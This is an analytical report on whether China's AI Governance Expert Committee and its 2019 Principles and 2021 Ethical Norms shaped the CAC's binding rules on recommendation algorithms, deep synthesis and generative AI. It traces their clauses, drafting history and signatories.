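# The Influence of China's AI Governance Expert Committee on Binding AI Rules

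## What is the committee, and which Chinese AI rules are binding?

China's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (the committee) is an advisory body with ties to the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Its members are academics and technology executives, and its chair is Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. The committee published eight Governance Principles for New Generation AI on 17 June 2019 (the 2019 Principles) and a longer set of Ethical Norms for New Generation AI on 25 September 2021 (the 2021 Norms). Neither text has legal force.

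China's binding rules on AI came from a different part of the government, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. The CAC drafted rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on AI-generated and AI-edited media in 2022, and on generative AI services such as chatbots in 2023. Some of the vocabulary in these rules overlaps with the committee's, which raises the question of whether the committee influenced it.

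### The committee and its members

The committee grew out of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in 2017. The plan aimed to have a first system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms by 2025. The office that carries out the plan created the committee, according to the official Chinese announcement of the principles, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of the same text with a short introduction, says MOST founded the committee in March 2019. The two accounts probably describe the same event, since New America also calls the plan MOST-led.

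Xue gave the committee's purpose as researching policy recommendations and finding areas for international cooperation. Neither task involves writing or enforcing regulations.

The committee started with seven members, according to New America. Five came from academia: Xue, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two were Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of the facial-recognition company Megvii. In its 2021 paper *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, the Berlin think tank MERICS still counted seven members, including Xue, Zeng and executives of the same two companies.

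No full roster later than that count has surfaced, so the membership may have changed without announcement. Xue still appears to be chair. An undated profile at Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, online in September 2026, lists committee chair among his current posts. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* lists Zeng as a member from 2019, with no end date.

It is less clear whether the committee still does much, because a title on a biography is weak evidence that a body meets. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), written for the Carnegie Endowment, includes a table of notable Chinese AI governance documents, and the committee's latest publication in it is the 2021 Norms. The table covers only major documents and stops in April 2023, so it doesn't show what else the committee has published since or what advice its members have given in private.

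Xue can also reach the government in other ways. The Tsinghua profile lists him as a counsellor to the State Council, and CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists him as a member of a separate advisory body that began work in November 2017. If one of his ideas appeared in a regulation, it might not have come through the committee.

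### What the two texts contain

Drafting the 2019 Principles was the committee's main job in its first year. By its own account, it collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted various parties. New America adds that the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations for the first meeting. The result is about two pages long, with eight principles for everyone involved in developing AI:

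- Harmony and friendliness: AI should serve human well-being and conform to human values and ethics. Abuse and malicious use are off limits.
- Fairness and justice: developers should eliminate bias and discrimination in data collection, algorithm design, product development and application.
- Inclusivity and sharing: AI should be environmentally friendly, narrow regional gaps and help disadvantaged groups adapt. Companies should avoid data and platform monopolies.
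- Respect for privacy: people have a right to know and to choose, and should be able to revoke permission to use their data.
- Security and controllability: systems should become more transparent, explainable and reliable, and gradually open to audit, supervision and tracing.
- Shared responsibility: an accountability mechanism should make clear what developers, users and beneficiaries each answer for, and people should receive notice of possible risks.
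- Open collaboration: disciplines, institutions and countries should work together towards a broad international consensus on governance.
- Agile governance: those in charge should respect the way AI develops, deal with risks as they find them, and keep studying the dangers of more advanced systems.

MERICS called this "the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics to date". It also cautioned against reading liberal democratic values into the phrase "human rights" in the first principle. The Chinese term, 人类权益, is looser than the English and means roughly "the rights and interests of humankind". The 2021 Norms do use 人权, the ordinary term for human rights.

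The committee again went through research, drafting and consultation for the 2021 Norms, according to its announcement, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*. It presented the Norms as a more detailed implementation of the 2019 Principles. They open with six basic requirements: advance human welfare, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve ethical literacy. Most of this restates the Principles, but the requirement on control adds a right to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. Under the requirement on responsibility, humans remain ultimately accountable.

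Eighteen specific requirements follow: five for managing AI, four for research and development, four for supply and five for use. Suppliers, for instance, should tell users clearly when a product contains AI, label its functions and limits, and offer an easy way to opt out. Researchers should strengthen ethics review when they collect data and develop algorithms. "Managing" covers making policies, regulations and technical standards, so the committee was addressing regulators such as the CAC as well as companies.

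The committee had no means of enforcing the Norms. Article 20 forbids the use of AI for illegal activities or to endanger national security, but no article sets consequences for violations or assigns an agency to detect them. Under Article 23, the committee itself interprets the Norms and "guides" their implementation. Under Article 24, government departments, companies, universities and others *may* (可) draw on them to write more detailed norms. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, opens with a translators' note that the document specifies neither enforcement nor punishments.

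Companies can still follow such a text voluntarily. Xue told the news service Yicai in June 2020 that more AI companies had issued internal policies based on the 2019 Principles (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). This is the chair's own assessment, and it concerns company policy, not regulation.

### What makes a rule binding

Chinese law ranks legal texts by who issues them. Laws from the national legislature rank above the State Council's administrative regulations, which rank above the departmental rules (部门规章) of individual ministries and agencies. The CAC's three AI rules are departmental rules. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classifies the first of them that way. In *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the CAC and three other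 agencies listed all three AI rules among the "laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules" on which they based their March 2025 labelling requirements for AI-generated content.

Article 91 of the National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) limits the power to issue such a rule to ministries, certain other State Council agencies and bodies that a law designates. According to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), the legislature made the last category explicit in that year's amendments. An expert committee created by a planning office does not fall into any of these categories.

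A department also needs a legal basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order before it can add to people's obligations or reduce their rights. This limit predates the 2023 amendments. *国务院关于修改〈规章制定程序条例〉的决定* (2017) added it to the State Council's procedures for rule-making from May 2018, so it applied to all three AI rules. The rules on recommendation algorithms accordingly open by citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and an older regulation on internet services. The committee's texts are not on that list, but little can be inferred from their absence, because a clause of this kind cites laws and regulations, and the committee's texts are neither.

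The State Council's notice to all ministries of 15 November 2021, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), limits the penalties they can set. Where no law or administrative regulation yet exists, a departmental rule may set a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a breach harms life, health or financial security. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval. Administrative documents that rank below rules may not create penalties, and any they contain are void, so a fine in the 2021 Norms would have had no legal effect.

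The rules on recommendation algorithms are an example of this. The CAC published a draft on 27 August 2021 and took public comments until 26 September. In the draft, a company that refused to correct a violation, or whose violation was serious, faced a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2021). In the final text, the range is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Toner, Creemers and Webster, *Translation*, 2022). The new maximum equals the State Council's ceiling, and the CAC adopted the final text on 16 November, one day after the State Council's notice. The dates suggest a connection, though neither document confirms one.

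These sums are trivial for a large platform, but the same articles also let regulators order a company to suspend information updates, which could cost it far more. A rule can also be binding without setting its own fines. According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the CAC removed the fines in its draft generative AI rules from the final text. Penalties under existing laws still apply, and where no law covers a violation, regulators can order a correction and then suspend the service.

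The last element is co-signature, in which several departments issue a rule jointly. The Legislation Law provides for this when a matter falls within the powers of more than one department, unless the State Council legislates itself. According to Sheehan, the CAC regularly drafts AI rules and then brings in other agencies for the final version, which gives them a stake in the rule and adds ways to enforce it. New signatories can also bring new content. When the market regulator joined the rules on recommendation algorithms, the final text gained an article against using algorithms for monopolistic conduct, which Webster thinks likely reflects that agency's role.

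### The three rules

The rest of this report refers to the rules by the short names in the table. MIIT is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. "Deep synthesis" is the official term for AI-generated or AI-edited media. The details of the Deep Synthesis Rules come from Sheehan.

| Rule | Draft for comment | Final text | Signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation Rules | 27 August 2021 | Signed 31 December 2021, in force 1 March 2022 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, State Administration for Market Regulation | Duties for services that use algorithms to select, rank or push content, or to dispatch workers |
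| Deep Synthesis Rules | 28 January 2022 | Signed 25 November 2022, in force 10 January 2023 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security | Labels and safeguards against misuse for AI-generated or AI-edited text, images, audio and video |
| Generative AI Measures | 11 April 2023 | Signed 10 July 2023, in force 15 August 2023 | CAC, National Development and Reform Commission, Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, National Radio and Television Administration | Duties for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China |

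The official order for the Generative AI Measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), confirms that the heads of all seven agencies signed them. The CAC approved the text at an internal meeting on 23 May 2023, and the other six agencies agreed to it. Wang Zhigang, the minister who had announced in May 2019 that the committee was drafting its principles, signed for MOST. MOST had signed neither of the earlier rules.

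The CAC published its draft of the Recommendation Rules four weeks before the committee published the 2021 Norms, and the comment period closed the day after the Norms came out. The published Norms therefore couldn't have influenced the draft, although they could in principle have affected the final text. The 2019 Principles were available throughout this period.

### What would count as influence

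The committee influenced a rule if some clause in it would be missing or worded differently had the committee never existed. Resemblance to the committee's work alone doesn't show influence, because other groups shared its themes. New America recorded that in the three weeks before the committee published its 2019 Principles, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its own Beijing AI Principles and an industry alliance released a draft pledge on self-discipline. MERICS credits Zeng Yi with a leading role in several of the period's main ethics documents, so even distinctive wording may not be traceable to the committee alone.

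The regulators also had their own reasons to act. An official Q&A on the Generative AI Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, attributes the Measures to instructions from Xi Jinping and the party leadership, to problems such as false information, privacy violations and bias, and to the need to implement existing laws. Any of these could have led regulators to write a clause resembling one of the committee's.

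Better evidence would be a drafter's account of using the committee's work, or a phrase or requirement that appeared first in the committee's texts and has no other plausible source. The influence could also be indirect, through another ministry or an intermediate document, as long as the clause depended on the committee. But if the CAC would have taken a privacy clause from the Personal Information Protection Law anyway, that clause doesn't count as influenced by the committee, even if its drafter consulted the 2021 Norms.

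## Do the three binding rules repeat the committee's principles?

The three rules share several themes with the committee's texts, including user choice, fairness, monopoly and ethics, but nearly all the shared clauses have a closer source, usually a Chinese law or an earlier CAC regulation. The clause most likely to show the committee's influence is the duty to conduct ethics review, which first appears in the final Recommendation Rules. However, its wording is closer to that of a policy document the CAC co-signed eight days before the committee published the 2021 Norms.

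Three tests help separate influence from coincidence: whether the committee's text came first, whether the shared wording is distinctive, and whether the drafters had a more likely source. These tests work best on the Recommendation Rules, because the Norms came out between the draft and final versions of those rules.

### Switching off recommendations

Article 17 of the Recommendation Rules requires platforms to offer either recommendations that ignore a user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. This requirement resembles the right to refuse an AI service in the Norms. But the CAC had already included the off switch in Article 15 of its draft, which Stanford University's DigiChina project translated a month before the Norms appeared.

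The source is almost certainly Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law. When companies use automated decisions to market or push information, the article requires them to offer "options not based on his/her personal characteristics" or a convenient way to refuse, as translated in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*. In Chinese, the law and the CAC's draft use the same phrase, 不针对其个人特征的选项 ("an option that does not target their personal characteristics").

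The timing is also consistent with this. The legislature passed the law on 20 August 2021, a week before the CAC published its draft, and public drafts of the law had been available since October 2020, according to DigiChina (2021). NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* also names the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the CAC under its Communist Party name, as one of the law's two principal drafters. Article 24 probably also supplied the Rules' ban on unreasonable price discrimination, since it contains a very similar ban.

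The 2019 Principles predate this law and mention a right to choose, but the key phrase appeared even earlier, in Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law. That article, in force since January 2019, required online sellers to offer shoppers search results that don't target their personal characteristics. The committee's version is also much broader. Under the Norms, people should be able to leave any interaction with AI or halt the system itself.

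### Discrimination and transparency

The draft Recommendation Rules banned "discriminatory or biased user tags". User tags are labels that a platform attaches to people to predict what will interest them. The 2019 Principles came two years earlier and called on developers to eliminate bias and discrimination, so they could have influenced the ban. But the shared wording is weak evidence of influence, because bias and discrimination were standard terms in AI ethics by 2019 and neither committee text mentions user tags.

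The final text omits the ban on biased tags. DigiChina lists its removal among the main changes, under the heading "Removing explicit discrimination protection". Platforms must still follow general principles of fairness and justice, and they may not discriminate unreasonably on price. The committee may have influenced the draft on this point, but any such influence did not carry over to the binding rule.

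Transparency has a similar history. The 2019 Principles called for more transparent and explainable systems. The draft required platforms to make their rules for search, ranking and recommendation more transparent and explainable or risk a fine. The final text only encourages this, without a penalty, though platforms must still publish the basic principles of their algorithms.

The CAC also rewrote the provision on explanations. In the draft, users who believed an algorithm had seriously affected their interests could demand an explanation and a remedy. In the final text, the platform must explain and bear whatever liability the law provides. Users lost the express right to a remedy, but a platform that ignores the duty to explain can now face a fine under the Rules themselves.

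### Monopoly

Both committee texts warn against data and platform monopolies, and Article 15 of the final Recommendation Rules bars platforms from using algorithms for monopolistic conduct. The draft did not mention monopoly, but it already banned improper competition, traffic hijacking and "self-preferencing", in which a platform favours its own products. The final text therefore extended the draft's existing competition rules, though it dropped the explicit ban on self-preferencing.

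In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) attributes the monopoly clause to the market regulator, as Webster does. The regulator, China's main antitrust authority, was then campaigning against anti-competitive conduct by large platforms.

The wording of Article 15 supports this explanation. The article forbids platforms from obstructing or disrupting the normal operation of services that other companies lawfully provide. Article 12 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which the same agency enforces, has contained almost identical language since 2017. The committee's texts have nothing comparable, so the market regulator is a much more likely source than the committee.

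### Ethics review

Article 7 of the draft required platforms to establish management systems, including ones for user registration, security assessment and data protection. The final version added 科技伦理审查, "science and technology ethics review", to the list. Serious or uncorrected breaches of the article can lead to a fine, so a familiar recommendation from ethics guidelines became a legal duty.

The 2021 Norms appeared early enough to have contributed, and they call for more than self-examination. Article 10 calls on researchers to examine their own work (自我审查), which AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) misleadingly translates as "self-censorship". Article 13 calls for stronger ethics review (加强伦理审查) during data collection and algorithm development to avoid bias. Neither article specifies who should carry out the review or requires a company to set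 up a permanent system for it.

MOST had already published a more concrete proposal on 28 July 2021, in draft opinions on the ethics of science and technology, available in English as CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The draft would have required institutions working on AI to set up ethics review committees. This proposal had no visible effect on the CAC's draft a month later.

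The closest match came on 17 September, eight days before the Norms. Nine party and government bodies, including the CAC and MOST, signed the Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms, a plan for regulating algorithms over the following three years. Under corporate responsibility, the plan directs companies to set up a 科技伦理审查制度, a "science and technology ethics review system". DigiChina's English translation omits this phrase, but the Chinese original printed below it includes the phrase. Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) also reported the requirement.

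The final Article 7 uses the same six-character term, while the Norms have only the more generic 伦理审查, "ethics review". Like the Guiding Opinions, Article 7 makes review part of a company's "primary responsibility" (主体责任). All four agencies that issued the Recommendation Rules had signed the Guiding Opinions, which also called for faster work on algorithm regulations. The CAC could have taken the clause from the Guiding Opinions, which it had signed, without consulting the Norms.

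Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, thinks the CAC was clearly the lead author of the Guiding Opinions, but that other ministries probably requested the references to trustworthy algorithms and ethics review committees. He links trustworthy AI to a think tank under MIIT and ethics committees to MOST. If he is right, the ethics review clause probably passed from MOST into the Guiding Opinions and from there into the Recommendation Rules.

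The committee could have contributed at the start of that chain, since it has ties to MOST and was drafting the Norms at around the same time. MOST's July draft lists "agile governance" among its basic requirements, and the last of the 2019 Principles uses the same term. But the World Economic Forum had published a white paper on agile governance in 2018, so the term may not have come from the committee. The texts are equally consistent with the committee advising MOST, MOST guiding the committee, or both drawing on the same discussions.

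### Two smaller additions

Two other changes to the Recommendation Rules resemble the committee's work. The draft of Article 8 prohibited algorithms that violate "public order and good customs", for example by encouraging addiction. The final text instead prohibits those that break the law or "violate ethics and morality" (违背伦理道德). Article 10 of the Norms contains the same Chinese phrase. This looks like a better match than ethics review on timing and wording alone, but the phrase is ordinary legal language. Article 1009 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2021, applies it to research on human genes and embryos.

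The final text also gained an article on older users, Article 19, which requires platforms to consider their needs in travel, medical care, shopping and dealing with official business. Both committee texts call for help for disadvantaged groups, but neither lists these needs. A State Council plan of November 2020 on helping older people with digital technology lists the same needs in the same order, which suggests that the article's details came from there.

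### The Deep Synthesis Rules

Both committee texts were public before the CAC released its draft Deep Synthesis Rules in January 2022, so they could have influenced this regulation. But by then the CAC also had its own earlier rules to copy.

The general ethics clause, for example, requires companies to "respect social mores and ethics", in Sheehan's summary. Article 4 of the Recommendation Rules contains nearly the same requirement, which was already in the August 2021 draft. That article closely follows Article 8 of the Data Security Law, which the legislature passed in June 2021.

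The final text again includes ethics review among the management systems in Article 7. It appears to have been a late addition here too, since the January draft's list did not include it. The Recommendation Rules were an obvious model. New pressure also came from above in March 2022, when the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version of MOST's ethics opinions, as CSET notes. Those opinions carried far more authority than the Norms.

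The consent clause requires services that edit a person's face, voice or other biometric features to remind users to obtain that person's consent. The Norms include a general right to consent to the use of personal information, but the Personal Information Protection Law is more specific, treating biometric data as sensitive and requiring separate consent. In April 2019, before the committee had published anything, legislators announced a change to the draft Civil Code to stop people from using technology to fabricate someone's likeness, according to Sheehan.

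Labelling also predates the Norms. In November 2019 the CAC and two other agencies required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information" made with deep learning. Labelling has a different purpose from Article 16 of the Norms, which says suppliers should tell a product's users that it contains AI. A label on a synthetic video is mainly for viewers, who may never have used the product that made it.

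### The Generative AI Measures

The non-discrimination clause in the Generative AI Measures comes closer to the committee's 2019 Principles. Article 4 requires measures against discrimination during algorithm design, the selection of training data, model development and the provision of services. The Principles also cover the process by stage, from data collection and algorithm design to product development and application.

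This similarity in structure is more specific than a shared commitment to fairness, but dividing AI development into stages is too common in technical and ethical guidelines to identify a source. Unlike the committee's principle, the Measures also list types of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, belief, sex and age. This clause was in the April 2023 draft, and the final version added health to the list. However, the CAC removed a separate, more specific article that would have banned discriminatory content based on a user's race, nationality or sex. The more specific protection on tags was likewise dropped from the Recommendation Rules.

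The draft Measures barred companies from using advantages in algorithms, data or platforms to compete unfairly, and the final text also barred using them for monopolistic conduct. The addition resembles the committee's warnings about data and platform monopolies. MOST signed these Measures and the market regulator did not, so the explanation for the monopoly clause in the Recommendation Rules is less convincing here. But the amended Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since August 2022, already prohibited companies from using data, algorithms and platform rules for monopolistic conduct. The CAC could have followed that law without advice from either body.

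The final Measures also call for "inclusive and prudent" supervision (包容审慎), which the draft did not. This overlaps with the committee's principle of agile governance, since both favour leaving room for innovation and adjusting as risks emerge. But the Measures do not use the term "agile governance", and "inclusive and prudent" was already established government language. A State Council regulation on the business environment applied it to new technologies and industries from January 2020. Sheehan reports that in May 2020 Tencent's research institute urged a "tolerant and prudent" approach (probably the same Chinese phrase) to synthetic media.

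Article 35 of the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress is an even closer source, because it applies the "inclusive and prudent" principle to trials of new technology. The final Measures cite that law as one of their legal bases, but the draft did not. MOST may have suggested the citation, since the law falls within its field. If so, the phrase is better evidence of the ministry's influence than of the committee's. The Measures contain no ethics review requirement of their own, although they are the only one of the three rules that MOST signed.

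### What the texts don't share

Some of the most characteristic parts of the rules have no counterpart in the committee's texts. The Recommendation Rules require platforms to spread "positive energy", a party term for uplifting and politically acceptable content. Platforms must also intervene manually in trending lists and front pages to make them reflect "mainstream value orientations". Sheehan traces these controls to CAC rules on online content from December 2019. DigiChina points out that a ban on algorithmically generated fake news also follows an article in the CAC's 2019 audiovisual rules.

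The algorithm registry is also absent from the committee's work. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file information about their algorithms, including a self-assessment, within ten working days of launch. The 2019 Principles call for systems that authorities can audit and trace, but they do not require companies to file information or single out services that can influence public opinion.

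The three binding rules leave out several of the committee's more ambitious ideas. None of the rules gives people a general right to halt an AI system, requires companies to prepare compensation plans for AI failures, or provides for continuing research into the dangers of more advanced AI.

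## Who shaped the three rules, and how much weight do analysts give the committee?

People outside the CAC influenced the three rules, but the ones researchers can identify are mostly journalists, companies and scholars with no known tie to the committee. The clearest link to the committee is that a commentary the CAC published two months after signing the Recommendation Rules cites the 2019 Principles. Analysts generally treat MOST as secondary to the CAC in this area. But much of the CAC's consultation is private, so advice from Xue or other committee members could easily have left no public trace.

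### How the first two rules came about

Sheehan's 2024 study, which covers the Recommendation Rules and the Deep Synthesis Rules, is the fullest account of the drafting. He traces the Recommendation Rules to a dispute over Toutiao, a news app that uses algorithms to choose stories for each reader. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, founder of Toutiao's parent company, ByteDance, told a business magazine that the platform didn't need an editor-in-chief and shouldn't try to teach its users values. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied that month with an editorial arguing that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary.

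In September 2017 the newspaper's website ran articles on three consecutive days attacking recommendation algorithms for vulgar content, copyright infringement and "information cocoons" that shield readers from other viewpoints. The following April, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan thinks the party mainly worried about losing control over which stories people see. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but now an algorithm chose the stories. All of this happened before the committee existed, so it can't have put recommendation algorithms on the CAC's agenda.

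Deepfakes became a public issue in China in February 2019, when an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. By then the CAC was looking for technical advice on both subjects. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of companies, universities and state bodies, to set up a "Cyberspace Technical Committee". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, led the new group with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

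The group drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and spread a "positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance, and by 2020 the alliance was certifying news systems against them. On deepfakes, it collected examples of software from companies and began developing ways to evaluate detection tools.

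The CAC therefore had its own source of expert advice from about the time MOST's committee began work. Both groups endorsed a right to choose, and ideas could have passed between them, since the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped to run the CAC's technical group and employed Zeng Yi, a member of MOST's committee. But the CAC had commissioned the technical group, so it is more likely to have taken any idea the two groups shared from that group than from MOST's committee.

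In December 2020 the party's Central Committee issued a five-year outline for building a "rule of law-based society". The outline listed many internet issues that needed legislation, including recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting both onto the list. The outline gave the CAC a mandate from the top of the party to regulate them.

The CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have drafted both rules. The CAC knew how to control online content but had less expertise in the technical and legal details of AI, so it relied heavily on outsiders. According to Sheehan, the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Some only give general feedback, while others write parts of the text. The CAC sometimes forms an official drafting group but doesn't always publish the members' names.

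The responsible bureau then sends its text to the rest of the CAC and other relevant ministries before releasing a draft for public comment. After the public responds, the ministries see a revised version. MOST could therefore have commented on the first two rules, possibly twice, without signing either.

### Outside ideas with known sources

The best evidence of outside influence concerns workers whose schedules and pay depend on algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation into food delivery. It described how algorithms at Meituan and Ele.me set delivery times so short that couriers ran red lights and rode against traffic. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and caused a public outcry.

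In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month, seven agencies led by the market regulator and the CAC told delivery platforms not to use "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times. In August the CAC released its draft Recommendation Rules, which included a clause protecting workers. Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted the clause. No drafter or adviser is known to have said anything similar about the committee.

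Sheehan's study is inconsistent about when the clause appeared. One passage groups it with changes made between the draft and the final text, while another says it was already in the draft. The second is correct, since *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*, a Cambridge University Press chapter by Shen and Liu, cites the clause as Article 17 of the August 2021 draft. It became Article 20 of the final text.

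Shen and Liu also write that these protections reflect "the principle of inclusiveness of AI". Inclusivity is one of the committee's eight principles, so without the advisers' account, the clause might have looked like a sign of the committee's influence. This is a good reason to be cautious about other clauses that match the committee's themes but have no drafting history.

The term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. In May 2020 its research institute argued that "deepfake" was an unscientific label that stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Chinese state media had never used the term before. The Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" that December, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 adopted Tencent's term.

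Sheehan doesn't know whether Tencent lobbied for the change or the drafters picked up a term that had become common. But the wording is distinctive enough to trace, and nothing else in the three rules can be linked to the committee as clearly. The change may also have worked against Tencent's interests, because the new term covered far more than face-swapping, and the final rules extend to AI-generated text and image enhancement.

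The origin of the algorithm registry is less certain. The legal scholar Liu Deliang made the earliest public call for one that Sheehan found, in 2016. A student had died after a bogus medical treatment he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu, and Liu argued that without a registry, nobody could tell whether Baidu had manipulated its results for money. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies.

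Sheehan presents both as possible sources. But Chinese regulators already kept registries of everything from construction projects to websites, and the CAC had created one for blockchain services in 2019, so it might have set up an algorithm registry without either suggestion.

### The committee's absence from Sheehan's account

The main text of the 2024 study never mentions the committee, Xue Lan or his Tsinghua colleague Liang Zheng. This is surprising, because a year earlier Sheehan had listed Xue and Liang among four particularly notable scholars in China's AI governance debates and said later papers would explore what these and other scholars had contributed. Of the four, only Sun Ping appears in the 2024 text.

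The omission is fairly strong evidence that the committee wasn't a main influence on the first two rules. Sheehan spoke to people involved in the drafting and looked for outside influences, including ones as remote as a city directory in New York. If the committee had been central, he would probably have come across it.

It is much weaker evidence about individual clauses. Sheehan concentrates on a few striking features of the rules and acknowledges that most of the drafting was done in private. He also leaves out the Guiding Opinions of September 2021 and doesn't discuss the late addition of ethics review to the Recommendation Rules. MOST, and possibly the committee through it, is most likely to have contributed to these two.

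### Who influenced the Generative AI Measures?

Sheehan left the Generative AI Measures for a third paper, but he notes in his 2024 study that a different part of the CAC, the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, appears to have written the draft. Bureau heads often have their own networks of experts, so the advisers may have changed too.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes unprecedented opposition to the April 2023 draft from China's AI policy community. Among other things, critics objected to the demand that companies guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which is practically impossible for a model trained on text from millions of websites. Scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied in private. The CAC approved a revised text only six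 weeks after releasing the draft, and the final version reflected many of the experts' suggestions.

Singer and Sheehan don't name the people who advised the drafters. Members of the committee may have been among the critics, but their influence would be hard to separate from that of the other critics. The government also had strong reasons of its own to relax the draft, so an adviser who argued for lighter rules that spring was recommending what the leadership already wanted. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, US export controls threatened their supply of chips, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023.

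Because MOST signed these Measures, it had a formal say in the final text. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as one measure of influence and note that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, came second, after the CAC. MOST came fourth of seven. However, the ministries after the CAC follow the State Council's usual order for listing departments, so their positions may mean little. MOST's signature shows that it accepted the text, but not which parts it asked for or whether it had consulted the committee about them.

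### How the committee could have reached the CAC

Members could also have advised the CAC directly. Sheehan reports in his 2023 paper that the CAC often uses scholars from think tanks affiliated with MOST or MIIT when it drafts regulations. Xue was well placed to help. According to MERICS, he directed Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance. Sheehan singles out the institute for its sophisticated reports on algorithm regulation abroad, which included recommendations for China.

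But advice from the institute would be evidence of Xue's personal influence, or Tsinghua's, not necessarily the committee's. Advice from Liang would be even weaker evidence of the committee's influence, because he wasn't one of its seven founding members. Sheehan doesn't connect either man to a particular clause.

MOST had other advisers. A researcher who co-wrote the Cambridge chapter carried out a project for the ministry in 2021 on major legislative issues in AI. MERICS also describes Guo Rui of Renmin University, a government adviser who was not a founding member of the committee, as an advocate of corporate ethics committees. He held this view before the CAC published any of its drafts. So even if MOST was behind the ethics review clause, the idea may not have come from Xue's group.

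The most direct link between the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the committee is the CAC's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a 3 March 2022 commentary on the Recommendation Rules. It cites the committee's 2019 Principles as one example of the many AI ethics guidelines that countries, organisations and companies had issued. The commentary also says that Article 4 of the Rules, the general ethics clause, absorbed "some important ethical principles in this field".

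This shows that the 2019 Principles were part of the discussion around the Rules, and that the CAC was willing to publish a text linking the two. It doesn't show that the drafters used the Principles. The phrase "this field" covers all the guidelines, not just the committee's, and Article 4 also closely follows the Data Security Law. The commentary also mentions the addition of ethics review to Article 7, but explains it as a way to make companies take ethics more seriously. It doesn't credit the committee or cite the 2021 Norms.

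It is also unclear whether the commentary's author helped draft the Rules. The English translation names no author, so a committee member could have written it. The author seems to have worked partly from the old draft. The commentary quotes Article 8 with the phrase "public order and good customs", which the CAC had replaced in the final text, and it numbers two different articles 19. Someone who had just helped finish the Rules would be unlikely to make these mistakes. There is no known commentary on the other two rules by a named committee member.

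### What analysts conclude

In January 2022, Sheehan compared three approaches to AI governance: the CAC's binding rules, CAICT's testing and certification, and MOST's ethics guidelines. He judged MOST's the lightest, because it relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. He thought its impact could be limited because the government was becoming more hands-on with technology companies. He wrote that the CAC had "the clear upper hand", with the most mature approach and the most bureaucratic power.

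The drafting history supports him on the CAC's dominance, but he may have underestimated what MOST's approach could achieve. His article came out four days after the ministers signed the Recommendation Rules but discusses only the August draft. It therefore doesn't account for the ethics review duty, an idea MOST had promoted that made it into a binding rule.

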